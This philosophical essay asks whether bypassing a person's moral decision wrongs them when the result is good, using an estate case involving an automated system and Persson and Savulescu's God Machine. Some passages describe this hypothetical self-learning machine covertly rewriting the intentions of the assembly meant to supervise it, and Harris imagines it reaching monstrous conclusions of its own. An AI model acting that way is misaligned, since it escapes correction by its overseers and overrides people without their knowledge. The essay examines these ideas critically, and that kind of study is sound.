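# Moral bypassing: whether taking a moral decision out of someone's hands wrongs them when the result is good

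## What it means for a moral decision to be bypassed

Moral bypassing means settling a moral matter without going through the judgement of the person whose decision it was. Suppose a woman has written a letter of apology to a neighbour and is still wondering whether she owes him one. Her husband finds the letter and posts it. The neighbour gets an apology he may well deserve, but she never decided to make it. Most people would expect her to be annoyed. Philosophers disagree about whether she also has a moral complaint if the apology was due and the quarrel is over. Their disagreement goes back to an old division over whether morality is chiefly about good results, the duties people owe one another, or the character from which they act.

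The phrase "moral bypassing" has no settled scholarly use, and the arguments about it come from several debates. Many come from the debate on moral enhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic techniques to make people morally better. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and sorted their arguments into six clusters, including one on whether the means of improvement matter ethically and one on freedom, identity and autonomy. William Simkulet, whose work the review covers, suggested the name "moral compulsion" for forcing people to do what a virtuous person would do freely. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends the best-known imaginary case, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. Other arguments come from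 work on paternalism, on whether anyone can have a right to do wrong, on moral worth (the credit an action earns by being done for the right reasons) and on the delegation of decisions to machines.

The cases in question meet four conditions: the decision was the person's to make, something other than their judgement settled it, they did not agree to this, and the outcome is at least as good as the one they would have produced.

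A decision can be someone's to make even when morality allows only one right answer, as long as nobody else has the standing to make it for them. Some philosophers doubt that people keep this standing once they are about to do wrong. A person can also fail to agree without refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* notes that someone may neither consent nor object because they don't know what is going on.

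The condition that the outcome be at least as good excludes cases where a bad result is enough to explain the wrong, as it would be if the husband's letter had restarted the quarrel. But according to the same encyclopedia entry, a person's good might include being respected as an independent agent or making their own decisions. If so, every bypass leaves the person worse off in at least one way. To keep the question open, "outcome" here means what happens apart from the loss of the decision itself. Consequentialists disagree about whether to count that loss when assessing an act's consequences.

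### The estate case

Ana's mother has died and left her everything. Ana had promised to give her brother half. The promise binds her morally, but he cannot legally enforce it. A computer system with access to her accounts makes sure he gets his half, which it can do in five ways.

| Variant | What happens | Would Ana have paid anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The system gives Ana reasons to pay. She thinks them over, accepts them and pays. | No. She meant to keep the money until she heard the reasons. |
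| Pre-emption | The system pays her brother while Ana is still making up her mind. | Perhaps. She had not decided, so the story can go either way. |
| Blocking | Ana decides to keep everything and tries to move the money out of reach. The system stops her and pays her brother. | No. |
| Alteration | The system changes Ana's inclination without her noticing. She comes to want to pay, and pays. | No. Left alone, she would have kept the money. |
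| Standby | The system would step in if Ana tried to keep the money. She pays, and it never acts. | Yes. |

Only Persuasion is clearly not a bypass. Ana would not have acted as she did without the system, but it influenced her by giving her something to judge, and she judged it. In Pre-emption, if Ana was going to pay anyway, the system made no difference to who ended up with the money, but it still took the decision from her. So we cannot tell from the last column whether a bypass took place, though it helps to show whether Ana is any worse off.

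Alteration is hard to classify because Ana gives the order to pay and would sincerely call the decision her own. It counts as a bypass only because of how she came to want to pay. The same problem arises in the literature on manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers the proposal to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, the proposal covers little beyond hypnosis, conditioning and a kind of subliminal advertising that is more effective in fiction than in reality. It excludes most guilt trips and nagging, since the target notices them and thinks about them. If it is broadened to cover any non-rational influence, it includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for an interview, and even an appeal to the Golden Rule that works by making people imagine how the other side feels.

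The border between Persuasion and Alteration has the same problem. Suppose the system asks Ana to picture her brother hearing that she has kept the lot. This appeals to her feelings, but it seems closer to Persuasion because it also draws her attention to a fact that bears on what she should do. A hidden adjustment to her moods seems clearly to be Alteration if it would have worked equally well had she owed her brother nothing. The definition does not clearly settle the cases in between.

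People disagree about the Standby variant. Ana considered the matter and paid, so her judgement apparently settled it, and the second condition fails. But her brother would have got his money whatever she decided. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* sets out the view that autonomy requires an adequate opportunity to do wrong, along with replies to it. Someone who accepts that view can say that Ana lost something before she began to deliberate, while someone who rejects it can say that she decided freely and that the idle machine took nothing from her.

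### Coercion, manipulation, paternalism and delegation

Moral bypassing overlaps with several more familiar ideas and coincides with none of them.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener, in *Coercion*, separates physical coercion, which determines how someone's body moves, from volitional coercion, which arranges their situation so that they must act in a certain way to avoid harm. A robber who says "Your money or your life" uses the volitional kind. His victim weighs the two options and hands over the wallet, so the robbery works through the victim's judgement. Similarly, if the system threatened to tell the whole family unless Ana paid, it would coerce her without bypassing her in the strict sense. Blocking is closer to force. J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, defined force by what happens to a man however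 hard he resists, and Ana's attempt to move the money fails however hard she tries. Pre-emption involves no threat and no struggle. Robert Nozick's influential analysis of coercion by threat requires the coercer to communicate a credible claim about what will follow if the other person acts, and in Pre-emption nobody tells Ana anything.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill distinguished between persuading people and compelling them, which is how Persuasion and Blocking differ in method. He thought that if an act would be "wise, or even right", that is a good reason to argue with someone or entreat them, but not to compel them. However, Mill did allow compulsion to protect other people, and Ana's brother stands to lose half an estate, so the distinction does not decide her case.

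On the usual view, manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. A cousin who exaggerates the brother's debts until Ana is sick with guilt manipulates her. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, says that it leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Alteration fits this description well. Pre-emption does not fit at all, because the system leaves Ana's way of reaching decisions unchanged and only makes the decision useless. Manipulation can also lead to the right act. Massimo Renzo's account includes cases in which the manipulator gets someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

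Paternalism is interference for the person's own good, as when a law makes motorcyclists wear helmets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens interference to include meddling with someone's decision-making as well as limiting their liberty, which would cover Alteration. The estate case usually differs from paternalism in its motive. A system that pays Ana's brother for his sake is not acting for her good, so it is not acting paternalistically. But the same bank transfer could have other motives. If the system's designers wanted to save Ana from becoming the sort of person who cheats her brother, their aim would be what the encyclopedia calls moral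 paternalism. If they wanted to stop the broken promise simply because breaking it is wrong, they would be closer to legal moralism, the idea that the law may forbid conduct for its wrongness alone.

Voluntary delegation does not count as bypassing, because the person has agreed to it. Suppose Ana finds the matter too painful and asks the system to work out what she owes and pay it. The system then settles the amount in place of her own judgement, but at her request. Agreement of this kind usually changes what a person can complain of. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) remarks that a patient who gives free and informed consent to an operation cannot say that the surgeon wronged him merely by performing it. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas 2008) makes a similar suggestion about a man named Smith, who improves his own motives and so arguably gives up some freedom to act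 on bad ones. Even if that freedom has value, Douglas writes, there may be no problem in restricting it when the restriction is self-chosen.

### Harming, doing wrong and wronging someone

Here, harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Doing wrong means doing something one ought not to do. Wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to them, which gives them in particular a complaint. Someone who cuts down a thousand-year-old tree on unowned land for fun may do wrong without wronging anyone. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, explains the difference by pointing out that a wronged person can usually demand something of the wrongdoer, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation.

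Promises are the standard source of such duties. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, someone who promises another person to do something owes it to that person to do it. So if Ana keeps the money, her brother has a complaint against her that a disapproving neighbour does not. The question about bypassing concerns a different complaint, the one Ana may have about what happened to her decision. She would naturally address it to the people who built or installed the system, whether or not a machine can owe anybody anything.

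Harming and wronging can each occur without the other. Bowen (2025) gives a standard example of harm without wronging, in which a victim permissibly injures a culpable attacker in self-defence. For wronging without harm, Meluvor (2025), in *Against Epistemic Harm*, borrows David Boonin's example of a would-be killer whose gun misfires, and adapts another from James Woodward. In the second example, a racist airline clerk refuses to sell a ticket to Quinn, who is black, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saves Quinn's life, so if harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, the clerk does not harm Quinn overall. Some philosophers take this as a reason to look for a better account of harm. Meluvor holds that the clerk wrongs Quinn whichever account of harm is right.

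Kiener relates harm and wronging through what Nozick called baselines. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does as he says. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. We judge harm by comparing a person's position with what would otherwise have happened and, on this account, wronging by comparing it with what they were morally owed.

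In Blocking, Ana ends up with half the money she would have had, though she had promised that half away and it is not obvious that she was entitled to keep it. She loses no money in Standby, and none in Pre-emption if she was going to pay. Any complaint she has in those cases must rest on something other than financial loss.

### Three families of ethical theory

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts, rules or institutions depends only on how good their outcomes are. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by the welfare of everyone affected. A consequentialist need not approve every bypass that turns out well, since a general practice of overriding people may still go badly. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, reports the argument that a policy permitting paternalism, even if it does some good, usually turns out worse over time than one that rules it out altogether.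 Consequentialists can also say that a person was wronged, if they understand the duty in question as a duty to give that person's welfare its proper weight.

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they breach duties or rights, even when they lead to better outcomes. The other argument against paternalism that Arneson mentions is deontological. It holds that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole. Followers of Immanuel Kant are often strict about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that denying adults the right to make their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them as means to their own good. Other deontologists accept that such a duty can give way when enough is at stake.

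Virtue ethics holds that ethics is first about good character and acting from it. It is usually traced to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by practice. Markus Christen and Darcia Narvaez, two of the writers in the review by Specker and colleagues, draw on him to argue that no short-term intervention can produce moral character, which takes mentoring through many situations over time. A virtue ethicist looking at the estate case will ask whether the brother has his money and whether anyone breached a duty to Ana. They will also ask whether she acted generously or honestly at all, and what sort of person she is becoming if a machine keeps her promises for her.

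## The God Machine: a computer that stops people from deciding to do grave wrong

The God Machine stops people who are about to do much worse things than Ana. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson described it in their 2012 article *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. They were replying to the philosopher John Harris, who had objected that making people morally better by biomedical means would take away their "freedom to fall", a phrase he borrowed from Milton. Savulescu and Persson thought that improving people's moral dispositions would leave them as free as before. But they also imagined a technology that would take this freedom away, and asked what would be so bad about it.

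### How the machine works

The story takes place in 2050. Scientists can alter the genes of human embryos so that outside equipment can read and control single neurons. A worldwide network that has replaced the mobile phone network carries signals from people's brains to the God Machine, a self-learning computer. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing.

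The God Machine does nothing most of the time. In the 2012 article, it acts only when someone has formed an intention to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, and will certainly carry it out. The would-be murderer then "changes his mind". He feels revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent person, believes the feeling is his own and credits it to his moral education. In their 2016 restatement, Persson and Savulescu also let the machine act a little earlier, when it detects that someone is about to decide on such an act. They add that it might instead make the person forget the whole thing.

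The machine ignores lesser wrongs, such as minor lies and infidelities in the first version and petty larceny and tax evasion in the second. The people in the original story disagree about where to draw the line, and whether adultery or cheating in exams should count. The machine itself decides to stop only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons close. The two versions don't quite match, since tax evaders sometimes go to prison. The machine has a limit because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself. They think it can be justified only by preventing something worse, such as killing, torture or rape, and petty theft is not bad enough.

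By 2050 the machine rarely has to act, because biomedical and other treatments have strengthened most people's altruism and sense of justice. People know it exists and suspect that it sometimes intervenes, but nobody knows how often or can tell by introspection whether it has just done so.

### Trading freedom against victims

The argument for building such a machine has three premises and a conclusion:

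1. Interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so it needs a justification.
2. The machine takes away only a little freedom, because it prevents atrocious acts and leaves people alone in everything else.
3. The people who would have been killed, tortured or raped gain a great deal.
4. The gain outweighs the loss, so the machine is justified.

To support the second premise, Savulescu and Persson point out that nobody is free to commit serious crimes now, because the law forbids and punishes them. The machine makes these crimes impossible as well as illegal. If that is a loss, they write in a passage that Specker and colleagues quote, it is "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims suffering from serious crimes". They also compare the machine with prison. A murderer serving a life sentence has lost far more freedom than someone whose mind the machine changed, and the murderer's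 victim is dead. This comparison strengthens their case considerably, because the alternative to the machine is police, courts and cells, which also restrict freedom and often come too late.

Savulescu and Persson also appeal to Mill's exception for preventing harm to others. They ask whether there could be a more moral way to prevent harm than getting someone to change his thoughts. The exception covers when society may interfere, but it doesn't follow that every means is equally acceptable, and Mill was not thinking of a power that rewrites someone's intentions.

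Other philosophers disagree about how much freedom is worth. Specker and colleagues report David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. They also report Bronstein's doubt about whether moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy. That doubt applies less to the God Machine than to a computer that corrected every lie, because the God Machine does not aim at perfection and would still let people lie, commit adultery and break promises.

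Savulescu and Persson think that connecting to the machine voluntarily, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, need not undermine autonomy. They would connect children and let them choose, as adults, whether to stay connected. But criminals are unlikely to volunteer. In their 2012 article, they therefore accept that ending serious crime would mean connecting some adults against their will, though perhaps not many if moral enhancement were widespread. The machine would undermine these adults' autonomy, but Savulescu and Persson hold that human well-being and respect for basic rights outweigh it.

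### The Freedom Lovers

Some people in the story, whom Savulescu and Persson call Freedom Lovers, care so much about being completely free that they take extra classes in moral enhancement. They receive advanced cognitive behavioural therapy to rid themselves of every evil intention and desire. The machine never has any reason to alter their minds, so on this account they keep their complete freedom.

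A Freedom Lover pursues a strange sort of freedom. She cannot keep murder open as an option, even if she would like to, but she can make sure the machine never interferes with her by never wanting anything it would stop. She then has complete freedom if freedom means acting on one's own intentions without interference, but she is no freer than her neighbours if it means being able to do otherwise.

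Young (2020) presses this second point in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*. Nobody has a grossly immoral alternative while the machine is running, so it is contested whether anyone, including Freedom Lovers, could achieve complete freedom. Young also questions the reasoning behind a Freedom Lover's decision to enrol, and argues that Savulescu and Persson's notion of complete freedom is too stringent. It does seem odd to call someone less than completely free because the machine removed one passing murderous impulse, when she has done everything else in her life exactly as she chose.

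Still, the Freedom Lovers matter to the argument because they show that the machine is a fallback. Savulescu and Persson propose it for cases in which moral enhancement has not worked well enough. People who reform themselves do so through their own judgement and never need the machine.

### Harris's objections

Harris calls the machine "horrific". He attacked it in his book *How to Be Good* (2016), and Persson and Savulescu replied the same year.

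One of his complaints is that people could no longer learn from moral mistakes. They answer that people could still learn from the lesser wrongs the machine allows, and that the results of grave wrongs are so horrific that it is better to do without the lesson. This seems right, since nobody should have to die so that a murderer can learn. But they don't address a smaller problem. A man who decides on his own not to kill can learn how close he came and what held him back. If the machine stops him, he either forgets the episode or believes that his conscience saved him, and he may then trust his conscience more than he should.

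Harris also compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is closer to entering a social contract, under which people accept laws that limit what they may do. Citizens of decent states live under many such laws, and we don't call them slaves. Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further, because people can break a law and risk the punishment, but nobody under the machine can commit the crime. They think the crimes are bad enough to justify this.

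The reply assumes that we should measure a loss of freedom by the number of acts someone can no longer perform. Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, measures it by the power that one party has over another. The techniques that stop a murder could be used to control anyone's motives about anything, so in Sparrow's view the machine removes people's freedom altogether, even if it hardly ever acts. Sparrow nevertheless concedes that preventing serious harm might justify such a technology. The disagreement is mostly about how large a loss of freedom the benefit to victims has to outweigh.

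Harris also asks how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine, as people can with public powers in a liberal democracy. The original article had no answer to this, but in 2016 Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly regularly review types of action on the borderline between what the machine should prevent and what it should permit. If people began committing one of the permitted types more often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would be on a permanent blacklist, and others on a permanent list of permitted acts. If members of the assembly were about to move something off either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that this limits democracy, and reply that democracy is not infallible.

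Constitutions also put some matters beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, but when a court strikes down a law, legislators can still think it was a good one and argue for it again. The God Machine would change their minds before they voted. It would bypass the people responsible for supervising it, without their knowledge. Persson and Savulescu also don't explain who would draw up the permanent lists, though whoever did so would hold most of the power. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about moral enhancement in general, arguing that if human beings can't be trusted with the technologies they already have, it is hard to see why we should trust them, or the institutions they create, with this one.

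In a further reply, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) argues that the machine might reach monstrous conclusions. Any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, he says, so nobody could rely on it to follow the programme its designers intended. If it concluded that beautiful sights and bodily pleasures lead people into temptation, it might engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, and they would never know what they were missing.

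Persson and Savulescu had already considered the simpler worry that the machine might malfunction and wreak havoc. They replied that it might still prove more reliable than a God who permits atrocities, but that comparison won't reassure people who don't rely on God. A defender could instead say that Harris has described a different machine, and that the question is whether anything is wrong with the one in the thought experiment, which stops murders. This is a fair answer if the aim is to find out what we object to, and Persson and Savulescu say that is their aim. They doubt that such a machine will exist in the foreseeable future, if ever, and want to know whether anything rationally justifies most people's hostile reaction to it. But the answer doesn't support building one. Savulescu and Persson also made Harris's objection easier to raise, because the machine in their original story teaches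 itself and decides for itself which acts are bad enough to prevent.

### Guaranteed behaviour and better motives

Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of inconsistency. He thinks they first wanted to *ensure* that people behave well and have since retreated to wanting to improve people's *motivation*. In a 2008 paper they argued that a tiny number of malevolent people with weapons of mass destruction could do enormous harm, that humanity needed enough moral enhancement to ensure that this would not happen, and that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. By 2016 they were writing about strengthening people's sympathy so that they more often do what they already believe to be right. Harris says they must choose between helping people to choose well and making it impossible for them to choose badly.

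He presents one passage by Persson and Savulescu as an admission. In it, they adapt an example from Harry Frankfurt, a device in one person's brain that would force a right decision if the person were about to make a wrong one. They write that it "does not count as moral enhancement in our vocabulary", because it does nothing to improve the person's motives and only removes the ability to decide on and do what is wrong. The God Machine is the same device extended to everybody.

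The 2012 article had already made this concession, stating that the machine is not itself a moral enhancement. A year earlier, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) had written that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. Harris is right that they also write of ensuring, since the same 2011 paper refers to the enhancement required to ensure that nobody wipes out life on Earth. But they explain there that they are claiming moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. It is consistent to want people to have better motives and also to want a fallback for when those motives fail.

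Harris shows that moral enhancement and the God Machine need different defences. Someone who gives money to a beggar because their sympathy has grown has arguably become a better person, but a would-be murderer stopped by the machine has not. Sparrow makes the same point with sedative gas, which can stop a man in the middle of an assault, though no one would think it had improved him morally. So Savulescu and Persson cannot defend the God Machine by saying that it makes the people it controls more virtuous. They have to rely on what it does for the potential victims.

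### Is the machine intelligible, and could anyone deserve praise?

Young asks whether the machine's intervention makes sense, given what philosophers usually say about how beliefs, desires and intentions are related. On a common view, people form an intention because they want something and believe that a certain act will get it. The intention then leads to the behaviour.

Suppose a man wants the insurance money from his business partner's death and believes that poison is the way to get it. The machine deletes his intention to poison the partner. He still has the same desire and the same belief, so unless something else changes, he has the same reasons to form the intention again a minute later. The machine could keep deleting it, but then the man would keep failing to intend what his own desires and beliefs give him most reason to do. Or it could remove his greed or alter his beliefs. That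 would explain his change of mind, but it would also change him much more than deleting a single decision would.

In the original story, the would-be murderer feels a sudden revulsion at the idea of killing, which suggests a third possibility, that a new aversion could outweigh his greed without removing it. This seems to me the best reply available to Savulescu and Persson, but it makes the second premise of their argument harder to defend. An aversion strong enough to stop a determined poisoner is a real change in his character, at least while it lasts, though if it lasts only a moment, the difficulty comes back.

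The machine's timing is also a problem. If it waits until the last moment, the victim may already be looking at the weapon. Young notes that a victim who knows about the machine would have no good reason to believe he was about to die, and might feel only the kind of fear people feel on a rollercoaster. But he would still find out that the other person wanted to murder him, which would presumably change their relationship. Stopping the plan early would be better, but the earlier the machine acts, the less certain it is that the person would have gone through with it, and some of the people it stopped might have changed their minds anyway.

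Young's other main objection is that nobody in the machine's world can give warranted praise, to others or to themselves, for abstaining from gross wrongs. We can credit people in our world for resisting the temptation to do something terrible because they know they could have done it, whereas people in the machine's world know they could not. Persson and Savulescu would disagree, since they hold that people who decide well for their own reasons deserve full credit if the machine did not intervene. Even if they are right, the machine leaves no trace, so in practice neither a woman who puts down the knife nor her friends can know whether she deserves the credit.

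How much the loss of praise matters depends on who loses it. Most people never seriously consider murder and don't expect praise for refraining from it. The loss falls mainly on those who were strongly tempted and held back. They may have the most to be proud of, but it is still hard to believe that their pride is worth a single life.

### The God Machine and Ana

The God Machine would not interfere with Ana, because breaking a promise is not a crime. Savulescu and Persson hold that interference is bad in itself and that only a greater bad can justify it, so by their reasoning it is not obvious that anyone should interfere with her. Someone who wants to bypass Ana would have to show that her brother's loss is the greater bad. Perhaps it is, if he is ill and about to lose his home, but the comparison with murder and torture does not help to show it.

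Ana does resemble the poisoner in one important way, since in both cases someone gets what they are owed but the person who owes it is left out of the decision. The poisoner spares his partner without having decided to in any sense that reflects well on him, and in the Alteration variant Ana pays her brother because the system has changed her inclination. The God Machine is useful because it holds the good result fixed, so we can ask whether anything is missing.

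Most people feel little sympathy for the poisoner, but there is more than one possible explanation. Perhaps bypassing someone's judgement does that person no wrong when the result is good. Perhaps it normally does, but he cannot complain because of what he was planning. This is close to the view of Persson and Savulescu, who deny that a right to autonomy covers atrocities. Or he may have a genuine complaint that is trivial beside his partner's life, just as a driver who swerves across a neighbour's flower bed to avoid a child does the right thing but still owes the neighbour an apology. Ana was not planning anything comparable to murder, and in the Pre-emption variant she had not yet decided to do anything wrong. If she has a complaint there, the case for the God Machine gives us no reason to dismiss it.

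## Whether a system that never has to intervene still wrongs anyone

In the Standby variant, Ana thinks about her promise and pays her brother half the estate. The system would have stopped her if she had tried to keep the money, but she never tries. She might never learn that it existed. If she has a complaint, it has to be about the system's power to stop her, even though it never used that power.

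People confuse two questions here: whether Ana deserves credit for paying when she could not have kept the money, and whether she was free and whether anyone owed her that freedom.

### Frankfurt's argument about responsibility

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that what he called the principle of alternate possibilities is false. The principle says that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. It seems natural, and hardly anyone questioned it at the time.

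Frankfurt began with threats. Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, he is not responsible for the act. But suppose he acts on his earlier decision, though he would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already made it. Frankfurt thought we should then judge him as if nobody had threatened him.

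A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides on his own to do it, and Black does nothing.

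Jones could not have done otherwise. Yet Frankfurt holds that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt therefore proposes a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

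Persson and Savulescu rely on this argument when they give full credit to people who decide well while a device in their brains stays idle. They don't claim that such people were free to decide wrongly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports that philosophers still have little consensus about such cases. One influential objection is that the twitch either guarantees Jones's decision or doesn't. If it does, his decision was settled in advance, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he could still have decided otherwise. Some of Frankfurt's defenders answer with cases that avoid this problem. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction and could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred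 to him. A device would respond to that thought by making him cheat. The thought could come at any moment but never does, and Joe cheats without the device intervening. He seems to deserve blame, although he could not have decided otherwise.

Whether or not this works, it concerns only responsibility. A woman who chooses to stay at home all evening is responsible for staying in, but whether her flatmate was entitled to lock the door is a separate question.

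### Locke's locked room

John Locke had imagined a similar case in 1689. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but "has not freedom to be gone".

Harris compares having an idle device in your brain to being in a locked room without knowing that the door is locked. He says you would certainly not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but think you would still *stay freely*, since the lock plays no part in your deliberation. They add a case in which you don't know whether the door is locked and freely refrain from checking because you want to stay anyway. They argue that it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on something you had freely declined to find out.

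This is a reasonable point about how the man stays, but it doesn't affect what he is able to do, which is what interested Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Locke thought of liberty as a two-way power, to do something or not do it as one wills, and never explained what it would be to perform an action freely, though at least one interpreter disagrees. So on Locke's account Ana pays voluntarily but is not free to keep the money.

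Ana is closer to the man in the room than to Jones. The system would block her attempt to move the money, but it would not interfere with her decision. The encyclopedia's entry on alternative possibilities distinguishes staying in the room, which the man could not avoid, from deciding to stay, which he could have avoided by trying the door. Likewise, Ana could have decided to keep everything and then failed. Even someone who rejects Frankfurt's argument can therefore give her credit for deciding to pay. She would lose that credit if she knew about the system and paid only because resisting was pointless.

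### The passport, the painkillers and the Italian language

Harris gives three examples of people who lose something and never find out. In the first, the authorities secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, and you go on being proud of the passport and reassured by it. In the second, a seriously ill person has hoarded painkillers so that she can choose when to die, and the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills. She dies without ever trying to take them. In the third, the machine removes Harris's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and he never tries to speak it again. Harris thinks it implausible that these people have suffered no harm or injury.

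He argues against the idea, which he attributes to Persson and Savulescu, that people lose a freedom only when they try to use it and fail. Their 2012 remarks about Freedom Lovers do suggest something like this. But in 2016 they wrote that the God Machine removes even the ability to commit grave wrongs. In *Enharrisment*, a short further reply to Harris, they grant that the machine undermines freedom and argue that other values, such as well-being, might justify it.

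Each of Harris's victims has lost an option, but it is less clear that each has been harmed. Someone who never travels stays home whether or not his passport is valid. Perhaps being able to leave is part of a good life even for those who stay, in which case he is slightly worse off without a valid passport. This argument is most convincing for the ability to speak Italian, since people value knowing a language for reasons beyond using it.

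Showing that someone has wronged these people is easier, but the lost option is not enough to show it. Suppose a computer fault cancels the passport, the painkillers lose their strength with age, and a tiny stroke takes away the man's Italian. The same options disappear, but nobody has wronged anyone. In Harris's versions, somebody cancels a document that its holder is entitled to, steals a patient's medicine and leaves her relying on a fake, or tampers with a sleeping man's brain. These acts breach duties when they are done, even if the victim never notices. Harris is right that the man has a complaint even if he never tries to speak Italian.

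The Standby case may involve comparable acts. Somebody gave the system access to Ana's accounts, perhaps without asking her, and in Persson and Savulescu's version somebody put a device in her head. The system also has to watch her, so it is not completely idle. Persson and Savulescu reply that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating their privacy, so perhaps people have no right to privacy. But someone who is content for God to know her thoughts may still have good reason to keep them from others, such as her bank.

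We can remove these complaints by supposing that the bank set the system up lawfully and sees nothing it doesn't already see. Harris's examples are then less help, because they involve options people are entitled to, or at least that he thinks they should have, whereas Ana has lost the option of keeping money she promised to someone else. A closer parallel would be a man whose passport works everywhere except at the border of one country, which he has promised his wife never to visit. It is much less obvious that he has a complaint.

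### Sparrow's argument from the kindly master

Suppose an official could cancel your passport whenever he liked, but he is fond of you and never will. You can travel wherever you want, yet Philip Pettit would say that you are not fully free, because you travel only as long as the official lets you. Pettit's own example is a slave whose benevolent master could thwart every one of the slave's plans but chooses to leave him alone. Most people would agree that the slave is still unfree.

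Pettit calls the freedom that the slave lacks non-domination. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can do it at will and nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they judge those interests. One party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering.

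Sparrow had applied this idea to the God Machine ten years earlier. He claimed that the machine removes people's freedom altogether, because it could control anyone's motives and so dominates even those who never think of murder. This goes further than Pettit's theory. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that Pettit holds that non-domination comes in degrees of intensity and extent. A system that can reach Ana's bank accounts dominates her in what she does with her money, but not in whom she marries. The God Machine can alter any motive, so it comes much closer to removing her freedom altogether.

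Frankfurt remarked in a footnote that Jones would be just as responsible if we replaced Black with a programmed machine, or with natural forces that involve no will. On Pettit's account, that replacement would matter a great deal. A mountain range that keeps a man in a valley is an obstacle, but it doesn't put him under anyone's power. Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't answer Sparrow's, because Frankfurt asks what explains an action, while Pettit asks whether the person needed anyone's permission to act differently.

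### Fixed rules, public control and the people behind the machine

Sparrow's argument depends on the machine being able to act differently. Suppose engineers have built Ana's system so that it can only pay her brother his half, and nobody can alter it. Then it is hard to say that she is subject to anyone's will. In his 2023 paper on superintelligent AI, Sparrow accepts that human freedom could survive alongside an AI that *could not* act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from ours. In his view, an AI that could hurt us would still be our master even if it didn't want to hurt us.

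Pettit's later wording complicates the answer. In a passage that Luck quotes, his concern is interference that is "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". Ana has no control over a rule that nobody can change, so by this test the system might still dominate her. The earlier test seems to suit her case better. The engineers imposed their will on her when they built the system, and she may have a complaint about that, but the system itself is more like a fixed obstacle than a person with power over her.

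The God Machine, by contrast, teaches itself and decides for itself what to prevent. Pettit doesn't object to power as such. He thinks that laws can restrict people without dominating them if people can effectively contest what the state does. Sparrow adds that citizens must also be able to check a government that fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Persson and Savulescu's elected assembly, which reviews borderline cases, partly meets these conditions. But the machine would change the minds of members who were about to alter the permanent lists, and ordinary citizens can't contest an intervention they don't know has happened. Sparrow's earlier paper also warns that even a democratic programme of moral enhancement would impose the majority's moral views on the minority.

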